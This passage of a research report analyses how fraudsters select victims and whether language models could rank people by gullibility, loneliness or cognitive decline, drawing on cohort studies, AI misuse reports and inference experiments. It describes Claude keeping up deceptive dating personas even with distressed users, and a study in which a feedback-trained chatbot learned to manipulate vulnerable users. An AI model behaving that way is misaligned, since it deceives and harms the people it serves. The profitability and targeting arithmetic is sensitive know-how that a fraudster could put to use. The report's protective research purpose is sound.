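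In a separate extortion case, a criminal stole data from organisations, had Claude study their finances and set ransoms accordingly, with some demands above $500,000. Anthropic's reconstruction of one of the plans includes an option to threaten an organisation's major donors individually. This is a form of selection by expected loss. It does not depend on how easily victims can be deceived, because a blackmailer who really holds the data does not need to make anyone believe something false.

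### How targets were chosen in the cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that AI was carrying out much of the work in the cyberattacks the company investigated, but that people generally still chose the targets. A Russian espionage group was a partial exception because it used AI to gather public information and build target lists for phishing. But the group was after Ukrainian and European officials and makers of military drones, so it chose people more for where they worked than for their character.

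*Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* (Kapko, 2026) reports allegations that three men impersonated chief executives and lawyers to persuade companies to send them large wire transfers. They allegedly targeted accounting staff, an obvious choice because they can move a company's money. The reported use of AI was in the impersonation, and choosing people by job title requires neither AI nor an estimate of how gullible they are.

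One case in Anthropic's September report resembles the old trade in names. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays, used AI while developing a shop for stolen payment cards. The shop offered cardholders' personal details and an interactive map of their addresses, which buyers could presumably use to look for victims in wealthy areas. The same operator also combined several French data leaks, one with about 400,000 records, into a searchable service. Unlike Epsilon, the shop apparently offered no predictions of who would respond to a solicitation.

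### A network of dating apps

The studio behind the largest fraud against individuals that Anthropic described in September had little need to choose its victims in advance. The studio, based in China, ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles users saw were AI personas, mostly run by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Users had a limited number of messages and matches, and bought more with in-app coins.

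Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or as many as 94 for each person. At that scale, the operation fits the theory that fraudsters don't need to select victims early when conversation takes little effort. People selected themselves by installing the app, much as victims of a public lure do, and the studio could then talk to all of them. The scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied screen new contacts before spending time on them, but a dating app that earns money each time somebody buys more messages has less reason to screen.

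The studio did sort its users later on. Its software tracked which of them had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. This measured susceptibility by each person's reaction to the actual deception, so it was probably more accurate than anything the studio could have inferred from a file beforehand. Anthropic does not say what the studio did with the information. It might have dropped the doubters before they could complain to an app store, which would mean using susceptibility to decide whom to pursue. It might also have sent them to one of the real people it paid to make video calls and follow users on social media, whose main purpose was to make the apps seem genuine. That would make a sceptical user easier to deceive.

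Claude stayed in character in effectively all of the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Its instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and nothing in any single exchange showed that users were paying for messages and believed their match was human. In a small number of cases, including some where users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised in its reasoning that someone might be coming to harm but still replied as the persona. Investigators could see the deception only when they looked at the apps, accounts and payments together.

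A request to rank people could be hard to recognise as part of a fraud. If a company had asked an assistant in 2016 to predict who would answer a mailing, and had attached records of earlier customers, the request would have looked like routine marketing. It would have become suspicious only if the assistant had also seen the letter being mailed, or had known that a court had shut down the business the records came from.

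### How often it happens, and what AI adds

Two well-documented companies sold lists to postal frauds for years, so fraudsters certainly pay for help choosing victims. It is much harder to say how many other frauds rely on such help. Prosecutors could reconstruct what Epsilon did because a large company keeps emails, invoices and customer records, and because its employees had to explain themselves in court. A fraudster who asks an AI model to sort a stolen file involves far fewer people, and if he runs the model on his own computer, no AI company will have a copy of the request.

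The published AI cases cannot fill the gap. Those in Anthropic's September report all involve one company's models, and Anthropic chose them because they were notable or novel, warning that they "aren't typical misuse". Someone who asks a chatbot to pick the 20 most trusting people from a spreadsheet might do a good deal of harm without being notable or novel enough to appear in such a report.

Court cases also come years after the events. Epsilon's last admitted sale was in 2017, the company was charged in 2021, and the jury gave its verdict in 2024. If a case about AI rankings took as long, a fraudster who stopped at the end of 2026 would face a jury in about 2033. The lack of such cases today is therefore weak evidence that nobody is using AI in this way.

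Even a conviction might not show how much the AI contributed. An AI company can see the ranking a user asked for, but usually not who later paid. Prosecutors may learn who paid, but not how many victims the fraudster would have found with a broker's list. Measuring uplift would require results from both methods on the same population. The broker's list is hard to beat because it costs only seven cents a name and draws on what millions of people have done with their money, while a language model's ranking would be a guess based on a few lines about each person.

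A language model may have an advantage where there are no earlier buyers to learn from. A response model built on sweepstakes victims might be of little use for a new kind of investment scam, whereas a language model can attempt a ranking from a description of the scam. The uplift also depends on which lists fraudsters can still buy. Epsilon closed its Direct to Consumer Unit, and both companies agreed to check their clients more carefully. If other brokers have done the same, some fraudsters who could once have bought a ranked list may now have only an unranked, stolen customer file. In that case, a language model that ranked those people even moderately well would provide more uplift than it would have in 2016.

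## Cohort studies and surveys: who loses money to scams and how well it can be predicted

A list broker or a language model can pick out likely scam victims only if the facts in a person's file help predict what that person will do. Researchers who study elder fraud have looked for such predictors with far better information than a fraudster usually has, including memory tests, medical examinations and years of follow-up. They want to protect people, but their results also suggest how accurately people could be ranked by vulnerability. Most of this work concerns gullibility, isolation and cognitive decline.

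Many of the studies don't measure fraud. Some compare one questionnaire with another, so they show only that people who score badly on one also score badly on the other. Others measure financial exploitation, which includes theft by relatives, and a relative can steal without deceiving the victim. *Examining Health and Wealth Correlates of Perceived Financial Vulnerability* describes a population survey in which family members taking money accounted for 60% of the cases.

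### Gullibility

Researchers usually measure gullibility by asking people about their habits and beliefs. In the Rush Memory and Aging Project, which has followed older people in the Chicago area since 1997, participants rate their agreement with five statements on a seven-point scale. The statements cover topics such as talking to telemarketers and offers that seem too good to be true, and a higher average means lower scam awareness. *Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults* (Beach, Czaja and colleagues, 2020) instead asked people to rate the credibility of six scam scenarios, including a sweepstake and an investment.

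The best check on whether such answers reflect behaviour is an experiment by Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*. In late 2021 they sent letters from an invented agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, to 644 Rush participants, whose average age was 86. A live caller then phoned to tell them about suspicious activity on their benefits file. The researchers had not told participants that this was an experiment. Of the participants, 441 never spoke to the caller, 97 spoke but were sceptical, and 106 (16.4%) went along with the story or gave personal information. Nobody lost money, so the experiment measured only an early step in a fraud.

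Those who complied had worse scam awareness, averaging 2.55 (higher is worse) against 2.25 for the sceptics and 2.17 for the people who never spoke. The difference was statistically significant but less than half the typical spread of scores within each group. A general measure of trust in other people did not differ significantly between the groups.

Yang, Hackett and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,918 people in three samples for *Psychological, social, and health-related factors predict risk for financial exploitation*. Those who were easier to persuade, or worse at noticing signs that someone was untrustworthy, reported more exploitation. But each person answered all the questions in one sitting, so people who had already been defrauded may well have described themselves as easy to persuade because of it.

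### Isolation, depression and bereavement

Isolation can mean living alone, seldom seeing anyone or feeling lonely, and only loneliness has a clear link with repeated fraud. In *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 823 people aged 60 and over at addresses from which somebody had recently sent money to a mail fraud. US postal inspectors had identified the addresses from intercepted envelopes. Each additional point on a three-point loneliness scale was associated with 46% more frauds in the past year. The number of frauds did not differ significantly by whether people lived alone or how often they had contact with friends and family. This matters for victim selection because a marketing file is more likely to show who lives alone than who feels lonely.

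Everyone in this sample came from a household that had already paid, so the survey cannot show whether loneliness makes a first payment more likely. In the Rush experiment, average loneliness was almost the same among people who complied, those who were sceptical and those who never spoke. Loneliness may matter more when a scam offers company or hope than when it offers to fix a problem with a benefits file.

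Questionnaire studies can also exaggerate the role of isolation. *Perceived Financial Vulnerability Is Related to Perceived Cognitive Impairment and Living Alone* (Lichtenberg, Tocco and Moray, 2021) found a correlation of 0.21 between living alone and a financial vulnerability score in 258 older adults, which would explain about 4% of the variation in scores. A short form of the same scale includes a question about how often people wish they had someone to talk to about money. People who live alone may answer it differently without being any easier to deceive.

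Fraud can also cause isolation. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, a systematic review, describes victims who withdrew from other people out of shame and lost trust. A survey that finds victims to be lonelier therefore doesn't show whether the loneliness or the fraud came first. Han, Lim and colleagues (2022) followed people over time in *Interpersonal Dysfunction Predicts Subsequent Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Adults*, but their study had only 26 participants, lasted six months and used another vulnerability score as its outcome.

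The evidence on depression is somewhat better. Earlier researchers used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running national survey of older Americans, and found that people with more depressive symptoms were more likely to report fraud over the following four years. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* calls mental health the most powerful psychological factor in online fraud, but for depression it gives only a p-value of 0.03, which doesn't measure the size of the effect. Yu and colleagues found no difference in depressive symptoms between their groups, but this was a weak test because few of their participants had many symptoms.

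Bereavement has the least evidence, although the criminologist Mark Button, interviewed for Which?'s *How vulnerable are you to scams?* (2025), describes the recently widowed as very vulnerable. DeLiema and colleagues found that unmarried people reported as many frauds as married people. But their comparison groups people widowed two months ago with those widowed twenty years ago, and if grief makes people more vulnerable, the effect is presumably strongest in the first months.

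### Cognitive decline

The Rush researchers measure cognition every year with 19 tests. In a 2019 study, Patricia Boyle and her colleagues gave the scam-awareness statements to 935 people without dementia and followed them for about six years. Rush University's *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia* reports that 152 of them developed Alzheimer's dementia. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia* (2019), each additional point on the scale was associated with a 56% higher rate of dementia (95% confidence interval 21% to 101%).

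A follow-up study, *Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease* (Boyle, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,092 people. Its model estimated that dementia began at an average age of 90.9 for someone with a high susceptibility score and 98.2 for someone with a low one. The pattern held among the 770 people who had no cognitive impairment at the start, so poor scam awareness can apparently precede any memory problem that doctors would notice.

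These studies are prospective, but they use scam awareness to predict dementia, whereas a fraudster would need to predict from people's cognition who will pay. *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* comes closer to that. Among more than 400 Rush participants without dementia, those whose cognition had declined faster over the previous five and a half years were more susceptible to scams. But the outcome was again a questionnaire score, and in the 2025 study cognition explained only about 7% of the variation in those scores. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a high score will not necessarily become a victim, and that their scale may not be the best tool for predicting impairment in one person.

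In the fake-agency experiment, people with dementia were less likely to speak to the caller, perhaps because relatives or staff answered for them, but more likely to comply if they did. Among those who spoke to the caller, 15 of the 19 people with dementia complied (79%), compared with 91 of the 184 people without it (49%). Counting everyone, including those who never spoke to the caller, 18% of people with dementia complied and 16% of people without it. A fraudster with a list of the people with dementia would therefore have done little better per person called than one who called everybody, though much better per conversation. The numbers are small, and a different kind of approach might reach more people with dementia.

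### People who have paid before

The postal inspectors' records are strong evidence that households paid repeatedly. The original list had 16,903 usable addresses, but only 2,857 were distinct, so the average household had sent about six payments in 17 months. The Epsilon case also involved repeated payments.

Yu and colleagues found no such pattern. Seven of the 56 participants who said they had been fraud victims before (about 13%) complied with the caller, compared with about 17% of the rest. One possible reason is that people who know they have been defrauded become more careful, while the best targets don't realise they have been. More than a third of the people DeLiema and colleagues surveyed reported no fraud in the past year, even though somebody at their address had recently sent money to a scam. Some may have been answering for a spouse, but others had probably forgotten, felt ashamed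 or still believed in the prize. A fraudster's payment records would include these people, but a survey of self-declared victims would miss them.

### Why a significant risk factor can predict badly

A risk factor is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce so strong a link. But two groups can differ on average even when most of their members look alike. Discrimination is a more useful measure for ranking people. It is how often a random victim scores above a random non-victim, which would be 50% if the scores were assigned by chance. Herley's 90% and 99% rankings are based on this measure.

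Yu and colleagues did not publish discrimination figures, but their averages and spreads allow rough estimates, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve:

| Characteristic | Compliers against everyone else | Compliers against the sceptics only |
|---|---|---|
| Low scam awareness | 63% | 60% |
| Low financial literacy | 54% | 62% |
| High trust | 54% | 55% |
| Older age | 52% | 51% |
| Low cognition | 50% | 57% |
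| Loneliness | about 50% | about 55% |

Scam awareness was the most statistically significant of these characteristics, yet it would rank someone who complied as more at risk than someone who didn't less than two times in three. Combining several characteristics should improve prediction, but perhaps not by much. DeLiema and colleagues' model, which combined loneliness, finances, habits and demographics, explained 23% of the variation in how often people were defrauded.

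The most direct test of prediction uses the Perceived Financial Vulnerability Scale, six questions about how aware people are of their own finances and how much they worry about them. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) followed 304 people in the Health and Retirement Study who had answered the questions in 2018. In 2022, 19 of them reported a fraud that had happened since. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of fraud by 1.62, while age, sex, race, education and income did not predict it. Discrimination, meaning how well the predictions separated people who reported fraud from those who didn't, was 70%.

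| Score in 2018 | People | Reported a later fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 103 | 2 (1.9%) |
| Medium | 105 | 5 (4.8%) |
| High | 96 | 12 (12.5%) |

People in the high-scoring group reported fraud more than six times as often as those in the low-scoring group, but 84 of the 96 people in the high-scoring group reported none over four years, mainly because fraud was uncommon. The high-scoring group included 63% of the victims and 29% of the non-victims. For half of its members to be victims, the group would have had to include the same share of victims but only about 4% of the non-victims.

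These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 19 victims. A standard approximation puts the discrimination between about 57% and 83%. Leguizamon and colleagues also note that the survey only asked people whether they had been a victim of fraud, so some may have counted an attempt that failed.

A fraudster can tolerate far more errors than a social worker, because he needs only enough victims to cover his costs. In the earlier example with $20 approaches, under Herley's assumptions, a 70% ranking would give a lift of about three in the top tenth and a profit of roughly $100,000. So a scale that is nearly useless for predicting what will happen to one person could still be profitable for a fraudster choosing among 100,000 people. But he would first need their answers to the questionnaire, or a model that could predict those answers from other data.

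### Age and the type of scam

*Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) reports that researchers disagree about whether older people are easier to defraud. Older Americans report losses to the FTC less often than younger ones. But among reports to the Better Business Bureau's public scam-reporting service, people aged 65 and over had the highest share that involved a loss (BBB, 2026). The bureau calls that share "susceptibility", but it depends on how often people report scams that failed. If older people report more failed attempts to the FTC and fewer to the bureau, both results could be accurate without either showing who is easier to deceive.

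Surveys avoid some of that problem. *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026), a survey by AARP, the American membership organisation for older people, found that 41% of adults aged 50 and over had lost money to fraud at some point, compared with 38% of all adults. Older people have had more years to be defrauded, so the small gap is weak evidence that they are much more susceptible.

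Scores on the Rush scale rise with age, with a correlation of 0.32. But the people who complied in the experiment were about the same age as the other participants, and in DeLiema and colleagues' survey, people in their eighties reported no more frauds than people in their sixties. Neither study included younger adults, so they show only that age poorly predicts who falls for scams among older people.

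Age patterns also vary with the type of scam. Which? reported that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found people over 65 better than those aged 25 to 34 at spotting a mock scam email. When Ofcom used a fake social media profile, people aged 16 to 24 did better than the over-65s. Familiarity with the medium may explain both results. Spotting a fake is easier in a survey than at home, where nobody has asked you to look for one. In an older analysis of its complaints, the FTC found that people under 60 were 86% more likely than older adults to report losing money to online shopping fraud. *Caught in the Web*, by Mohd Ismail and Ramadhan, examined reported online scams in Malaysia and found that people aged 21 to 30 had the most cases in 2023. Those over 60 had few, probably in part because they spend less time online.

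Age is a better guide to how much money a victim could lose, though a few very large losses make up most of the total. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that the 6% of older victims who lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the money lost. A list of everyone over 60 would include these 6,769 people but would not distinguish them from tens of millions of others.

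### Whether anyone can be deceived at the wrong moment

Many fraud experts say that anyone can fall for a scam at a bad time, and they reject the idea of a gullible type. Knowable Magazine's *When scammers target seniors* (2026) describes Jane Isay, a former book editor who was 81 and living independently when a pop-up on her computer warned of a problem with her bank account. A man on the phone told her to withdraw her money before thieves could take it. Isay, who said she was "completely taken in," went to two branches to get enough cash, and a teller at the second one stopped her.

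If this view is right, almost everyone resists almost every scam, but then falls for one that arrives when they are tired, frightened or expecting such a message. The consumer group Which? found in 2022 that scams often succeed when victims are particularly stressed, tired or distracted. Whether someone becomes a victim would then be mostly luck, and information compiled about people in advance would do little to help a fraudster choose targets.

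Several of the results above fit this account. About half of the people who spoke to the fake agency complied, and most of those who did had no dementia. Seven of the 19 people in the Health and Retirement Study who later became victims had low or medium vulnerability scores. Even the models that use the most information leave most of the variation unexplained. But poor prediction doesn't prove that the moment matters more than a person's stable traits, because a rough measure of a stable trait will also predict badly. The six-question scale is rough, since its questions correlate only weakly with one another.

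Two findings are hard to explain by momentary lapses alone. First, vulnerability scores from 2018 separated groups of people whose later rates of fraud victimization differed sixfold, and a questionnaire completed up to four years before a lapse could not have detected it. Second, some victims paid scammers more than once.

Some of this stability may come from exposure to scams. DeLiema and colleagues found that fraud was more common among people who entered sweepstakes and stayed on the line with telemarketers, and such people probably receive more scam offers. A fraudster who wants people to pick up the phone would prefer them even if they were no easier to deceive.

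Anyone can be deceived, as experts say, but the most likely pattern is that most people have a small chance of it, which rises sharply on bad days, while a minority have a much higher chance for years. None of these studies approached the same people repeatedly, so they cannot show how much of the difference between people lasts.

Some temporary vulnerabilities can also be used to select victims. A divorce or a bereavement lasts for months and other people know about it, whereas nobody compiling a list could know that a man will be tired on a particular afternoon. Which? interviewed a victim who lost just over £900,000 to an investment scam that ran for nearly a year, while he was going through a divorce and a custody battle and caring for his elderly father. He had checked the company's reviews and made a successful test withdrawal before investing more. He might have scored as careful on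 a questionnaire about his general habits, but a file that mentioned the divorce would have been a better clue to his vulnerability, at least for that year.

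## Inference experiments: whether models can detect gullibility, isolation or cognitive decline

Lists of names rarely show that someone is going through a divorce, and almost never that someone is lonely or forgetful. A language model ranking people as fraud targets would have to infer these traits from other information. Researchers use the term attribute inference for deducing what a person has not stated from their writing or other traces. Models are good at inferring facts such as sex and home town but much less good at inferring personality, and researchers have hardly studied whether they can infer gullibility.

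### Facts people have not stated

Most current work follows *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which tested nine language models on the comments of 520 real Reddit users. The models had to infer eight attributes, including age, occupation, income and relationship status. In one of the paper's examples, somebody complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 concludes that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. Its accuracy ranged from 98% for sex to 62.5% for income, and it cost about a hundredth as much as human readers.

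The researchers did not know the true answers when they produced these figures. They read the profiles themselves, wrote down what they could infer, and tested the models only on the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" about. Eight attributes for 520 people would make 4,160 labels, so the test covers about a quarter of them. The figures therefore measure how often GPT-4 agrees with a careful reader when the comments contain a fairly clear clue. GPT-4's accuracy on the other three-quarters is unknown, and a fraudster with a list of names would need guesses about everyone on it.

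Scores on this kind of test have stayed at about the same level. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7% on SynthPAI, a benchmark of artificial profiles, and 84.6% on another benchmark, PANDORA. The system's main advantage is that it can point to the posts behind more than 98% of its guesses, which would help people decide what to delete.

Models can now also look people up. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, on 1,384 users of X, formerly Twitter, who had reported their own details in a 2018 survey. Given only their usernames, the models guessed each person's age group, sex, social class and politics. GPT-4o was right more than half the time on all four, and o3 on all but politics.

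The researchers compared these results with random guessing, which is easy to beat. One of the four age groups ran from 25 to 64, and the median age in the original survey was 33, so anyone who answered "25 to 64" every time would probably also have been right more than half the time. A second experiment used 48 accounts that the researchers had created. X suspended 21 of them, leaving little more than a name and a picture visible, but the models still gave an answer for every suspended account. A ranking built from such answers would look complete even though some of it was based on almost no information.

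Adverts can give people away too, because advertising systems show different things to different people. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, used more than 435,000 adverts that 891 Australian volunteers had seen on Facebook. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model had to infer facts about each volunteer from the adverts alone. The researchers compared it with guesses based on national statistics, and the table shows the better of their two statistical methods for each attribute:

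| Attribute | Guess from national statistics | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 50% | 75% |
| Age (seven groups) | 21% | 41% |
| Education | 27% | 45% |
| Party preference | 20% | 40% |
| Employment | 57% | 62% |
| Income (twelve brackets) | 9% | 9% |

Some of these gains may be smaller than they look, because the baseline used national figures and the volunteers clearly differed from the public. Guessing the most common party preference nationally was right for only 3% of them. A baseline drawn from the volunteers themselves would have been harder to beat.

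The result for income matters most here, since a fraudster may care more about a target's savings than about their credulity. On a sample of 100 browsing sessions, GPT-5 identified the user's sex 76% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For income, GPT-5 was right 11% of the time, when random guessing would score 8%. Better models might not help much, because the adverts from a single session probably contain little information about income.

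Chen and colleagues also noticed that socioeconomically vulnerable groups saw more gambling adverts. An advertising system that learns who responds to gambling adverts does something close to Epsilon's response modelling, though nobody set out to find vulnerable people.

### Personality

Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They measure how well a model infers these traits by correlating its estimates with people's own questionnaire scores. A correlation of 1 would be perfect and 0 would be useless. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the estimates account for.

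Language models estimate personality traits with modest accuracy. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Peters and Matz in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated traits from Facebook posts with correlations of 0.29 to 0.33. Another team obtained correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 from written text. Talking to the person seems to help a little. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of up to 0.443 when GPT-4 interviewed people itself. Even the highest of these correlations accounts for only about a fifth of the differences between people.

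*From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) reports a much higher figure that is easy to misread. Models received people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire and predicted their answers to other psychological questionnaires. The correlations among the predicted scores closely matched those among people's actual scores, with an R² above 0.88. This shows that the models captured which traits tend to go together, but a model could capture the link between agreeableness and trust and still misjudge whether a particular person is agreeable or trusting.

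### Gullibility

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the people a language model ranks as more gullible are actually easier to deceive. A few studies are similar, but each measures something else.

The oldest experiments predate chatbots. In *Do you really follow them?* (2019), Balestrucci, De Nicola and colleagues called Twitter users "credulous" if an unusually large share of the accounts they followed were bots, and trained a classifier to recognise such users. *How many bots are you following?* (2020) reports a later version that needed only information from the user's own profile and correctly classified 93% of almost 3,000 accounts.

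However, following bots is a poor measure of gullibility. Many bots post football scores or weather warnings, and their followers may know that the accounts are automated. An earlier team defined susceptible users as those who began interacting with a bot, which is closer to being deceived. Its model failed to predict how susceptible each user was.

*Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026), the most recent candidate, used language models to profile 14 cybersecurity professionals from their public social-media pages, for about 16 cents each. The participants then ranked four options the system had written for each of 12 questions, such as different ways a stranger might open a conversation. The system predicted a participant's first choice 52% of the time, against 25% by chance. It did best on questions about communication style and worst on those about personal interests.

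Casoria and Romano describe this as an indirect assessment of susceptibility. It is more relevant to tailoring, because the system predicted which approach each person would like best, not which of the 14 would be easiest to deceive. Someone who prefers a friendly message to a formal one may still ignore both. The participants were also security professionals from the researchers' network, who probably differ from the people on a sweepstakes list.

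The 1,384 people in the browsing experiment had originally taken part in a study of cognitive reflection, which is the tendency to stop and check an answer that feels right. This tendency is probably more closely related to gullibility than age or sex is, so asking the models to infer it would have been a better test, but Alizadeh and colleagues asked them only about demographics.

### Isolation and loneliness

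A model can often infer whether someone is single. In the Reddit experiment, GPT-4 matched the human label for relationship status 91.5% of the time. But in the survey of mail-fraud households, repeated fraud was associated with loneliness, which is harder to infer.

Varsha Badal and colleagues tried to detect loneliness in 2021 from interviews with 80 older people. When their models labelled someone as lonely, the label was right 94% of the time judged by what people said in the interview, but 76% of the time judged by a standard questionnaire. The interviewer had asked directly about loneliness, so the models were partly detecting people's answers to that question, which a fraudster's file would not contain.

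Studies of social media have a similar problem with labels. In 2019, Sharath Guntuku and colleagues studied Twitter users who had repeatedly written the words "lonely" or "alone". This method finds people who talk about loneliness in public, but a fraudster's preferred victim might be a widower who has told nobody he is lonely and has no Twitter account.

A model would have better evidence of loneliness once a conversation had begun, because a scammer can ask the person about it.

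### Cognitive decline

Research on detecting dementia from language has the best data of the three, because a diagnosis is more reliable than a questionnaire. In 2020, Saturnino Luz and colleagues ran a public competition using recordings of people describing a drawing of a kitchen. Half of the 156 speakers had Alzheimer's disease, and the other half were healthy people matched to them by age and sex. The organisers' best system classified 75% of the test speakers correctly, and the leading entries reached about 90%.

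Those speakers already had the disease. The same year, Elif Eyigoz and colleagues attempted the harder task of predicting Alzheimer's in people who had no cognitive impairment at the time. They used written descriptions of the same drawing from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed families in Massachusetts since 1948. Among 80 test participants, half of whom later developed Alzheimer's, the model predicted who would do so with 70% accuracy, on average more than seven years before diagnosis.

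Everyone in these studies described the same picture, which makes differences between people easier to see. Ordinary emails vary in subject and length, and relatives or software may have corrected them. A recorded phone call would be closer to the competition's data, but a fraudster would have to call the person first to get one.

Financial records also change before a diagnosis. In 2020, Lauren Nicholas and colleagues linked the credit reports of about 81,000 older Americans who lived alone to their medical claims. People who later received a dementia diagnosis were more likely to miss payments up to six years beforehand. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, with 7.7% of them missing payments compared with 7.3% of similar people who did not develop dementia. Selecting everybody with a missed payment would therefore find hardly more future dementia patients than selecting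 people at random. A bank monitoring an account month to month might do better, because it would see changes in the customer's own habits.

### When the trait is rare

Balanced samples, in which half of the people have a condition, make detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose that 500 people on a list of 10,000 are in the early stages of dementia, and that a model correctly classifies 70% of the people who have it and 70% of those who don't. The model would flag 350 of the 500, but also 2,850 of the other 9,500. Its precision, the share of flagged people who have the condition, would be only 11% (350 of 3,200). In a balanced sample, its precision would be 70%.

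| Share of people with the trait | Precision at 70% accuracy | Lift at 70% accuracy | Precision at 90% accuracy | Lift at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 1.4 | 90% | 1.8 |
| 5% | 11% | 2.2 | 32% | 6.4 |
| 1% | 2% | 2.3 | 8% | 8.3 |

Low precision matters less to a fraudster than to a doctor, and lift rises slightly as the trait becomes rarer. But the lift in this table is for finding people with dementia, while a fraudster wants people who will pay. Dementia is only loosely connected with whether someone will pay.

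### From an inferred trait to a victim

To identify likely victims from personal data, a model has to infer a trait such as gullibility, isolation or cognitive decline, and that trait has to predict who will be deceived. Both steps are uncertain, and errors in inferring the trait make the prediction less accurate.

An accurate dementia detector might barely help a fraudster find people who would comply. In the fake-agency experiment, 18% of participants with dementia complied, against 16% of those without it. Suppose a fraudster used a 90% accurate detector on a population where 5% of people have dementia. About 32% of the people it flagged would have dementia, which is 6.4 times the population rate (a lift of 6.4). If they behaved like the participants in the experiment, 16.6% of the flagged people would comply, compared with 16.1% of everyone. The lift for compliance would be 1.03, and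 even a perfect detector would raise it only to about 1.1.

The calculation is based on only a few people with dementia and one kind of approach. A fraudster who could get past any relatives or staff who answer the phone would gain more from the detector.

Questionnaire measures of vulnerability predict victims better, but they also lose much of their value when a model has to guess the answers. Nobody has measured how well models can do that. As an illustration, suppose their estimates have a correlation of 0.4 with the real scores, which is about the best anyone has achieved for personality from written text. Suppose also that scores follow a bell curve, that victims are rare, and that the estimates carry no other information about who will be deceived:

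| Measure | Discrimination with real answers | Discrimination with estimates | Lift in top tenth with real answers | Lift in top tenth with estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush scam awareness | 63% | 55% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Perceived Financial Vulnerability Scale | 70% | 58% | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Using a model's estimates instead of real questionnaire answers can make a scam unprofitable. In the earlier example, 1% of people would pay $1,000 and each approach cost $20 in labour. With real answers, people in the top tenth would be worth about $21 or $29 each, depending on the questionnaire, so the fraudster would make a profit. With a model's estimates, they would be worth about $14 or $16, so he would lose money. The estimates would make a losing scam profitable only if each approach cost between $10 and about $16.

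On present evidence, joining the two steps loses most, though not quite all, of the advantage. The illustration could understate the advantage, because a model may not need to infer a trait. If somebody has posted about sending a fee to claim a prize, the model can use that directly, and past payment is among the better signs that a person will pay again. A model could also combine several weak clues, and the published experiments used models well behind the best now available.

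It could be too optimistic for other reasons. Many older people write little in public, so a model would have far less information about them than it had about Reddit users. Susceptibility also depends on circumstances that a file doesn't record. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) cites a 2021 review that found 32 characteristics linked to falling for phishing, ranging from personality to email habits. It also describes a study that found that time pressure in a person's workgroup increased susceptibility.

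### A model that learned whom to manipulate

A system that sees how people respond can skip both steps and learn from that feedback whom to target, without estimating any trait. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this behaviour in a simulation meant to test what would happen if a company trained its chatbot to earn good ratings from users.

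The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In the most relevant experiment, it played a therapist to simulated users with problems such as gambling or smoking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each user's background and opening message. Some users were "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging their habit. Their backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, while those of the other users implied that they made their own decisions.

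Another copy of Llama rated each reply from the user's point of view. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then repeated the process. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in gameable users, even when they made up only 2% of the population, but still gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training, presumably because those tests contained few cues that suggested a gameable user.

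The users' backgrounds made it fairly obvious whom to target, so Williams and colleagues tried removing the hint. In one version, half of the users were gameable, and their backgrounds differed from the others' only in saying that they liked red rather than blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users whose backgrounds described them as gullible. It had evidently learned which cue came with better ratings, which doesn't require any understanding of what makes a person easy to influence. Epsilon's models identified responsive people in much the same way.

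In another version, gameable and other users began with identical information, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the rest, so it could distinguish the two groups, but only crudely. If the same rates held when only 2% of users were gameable, about 93% of the harmful conversations would be with users who were not. The researchers expect that the rates would change, because encouraging a habit earns bad ratings from most users, which would further discourage the chatbot from doing so when it could not tell whether a user was gameable.

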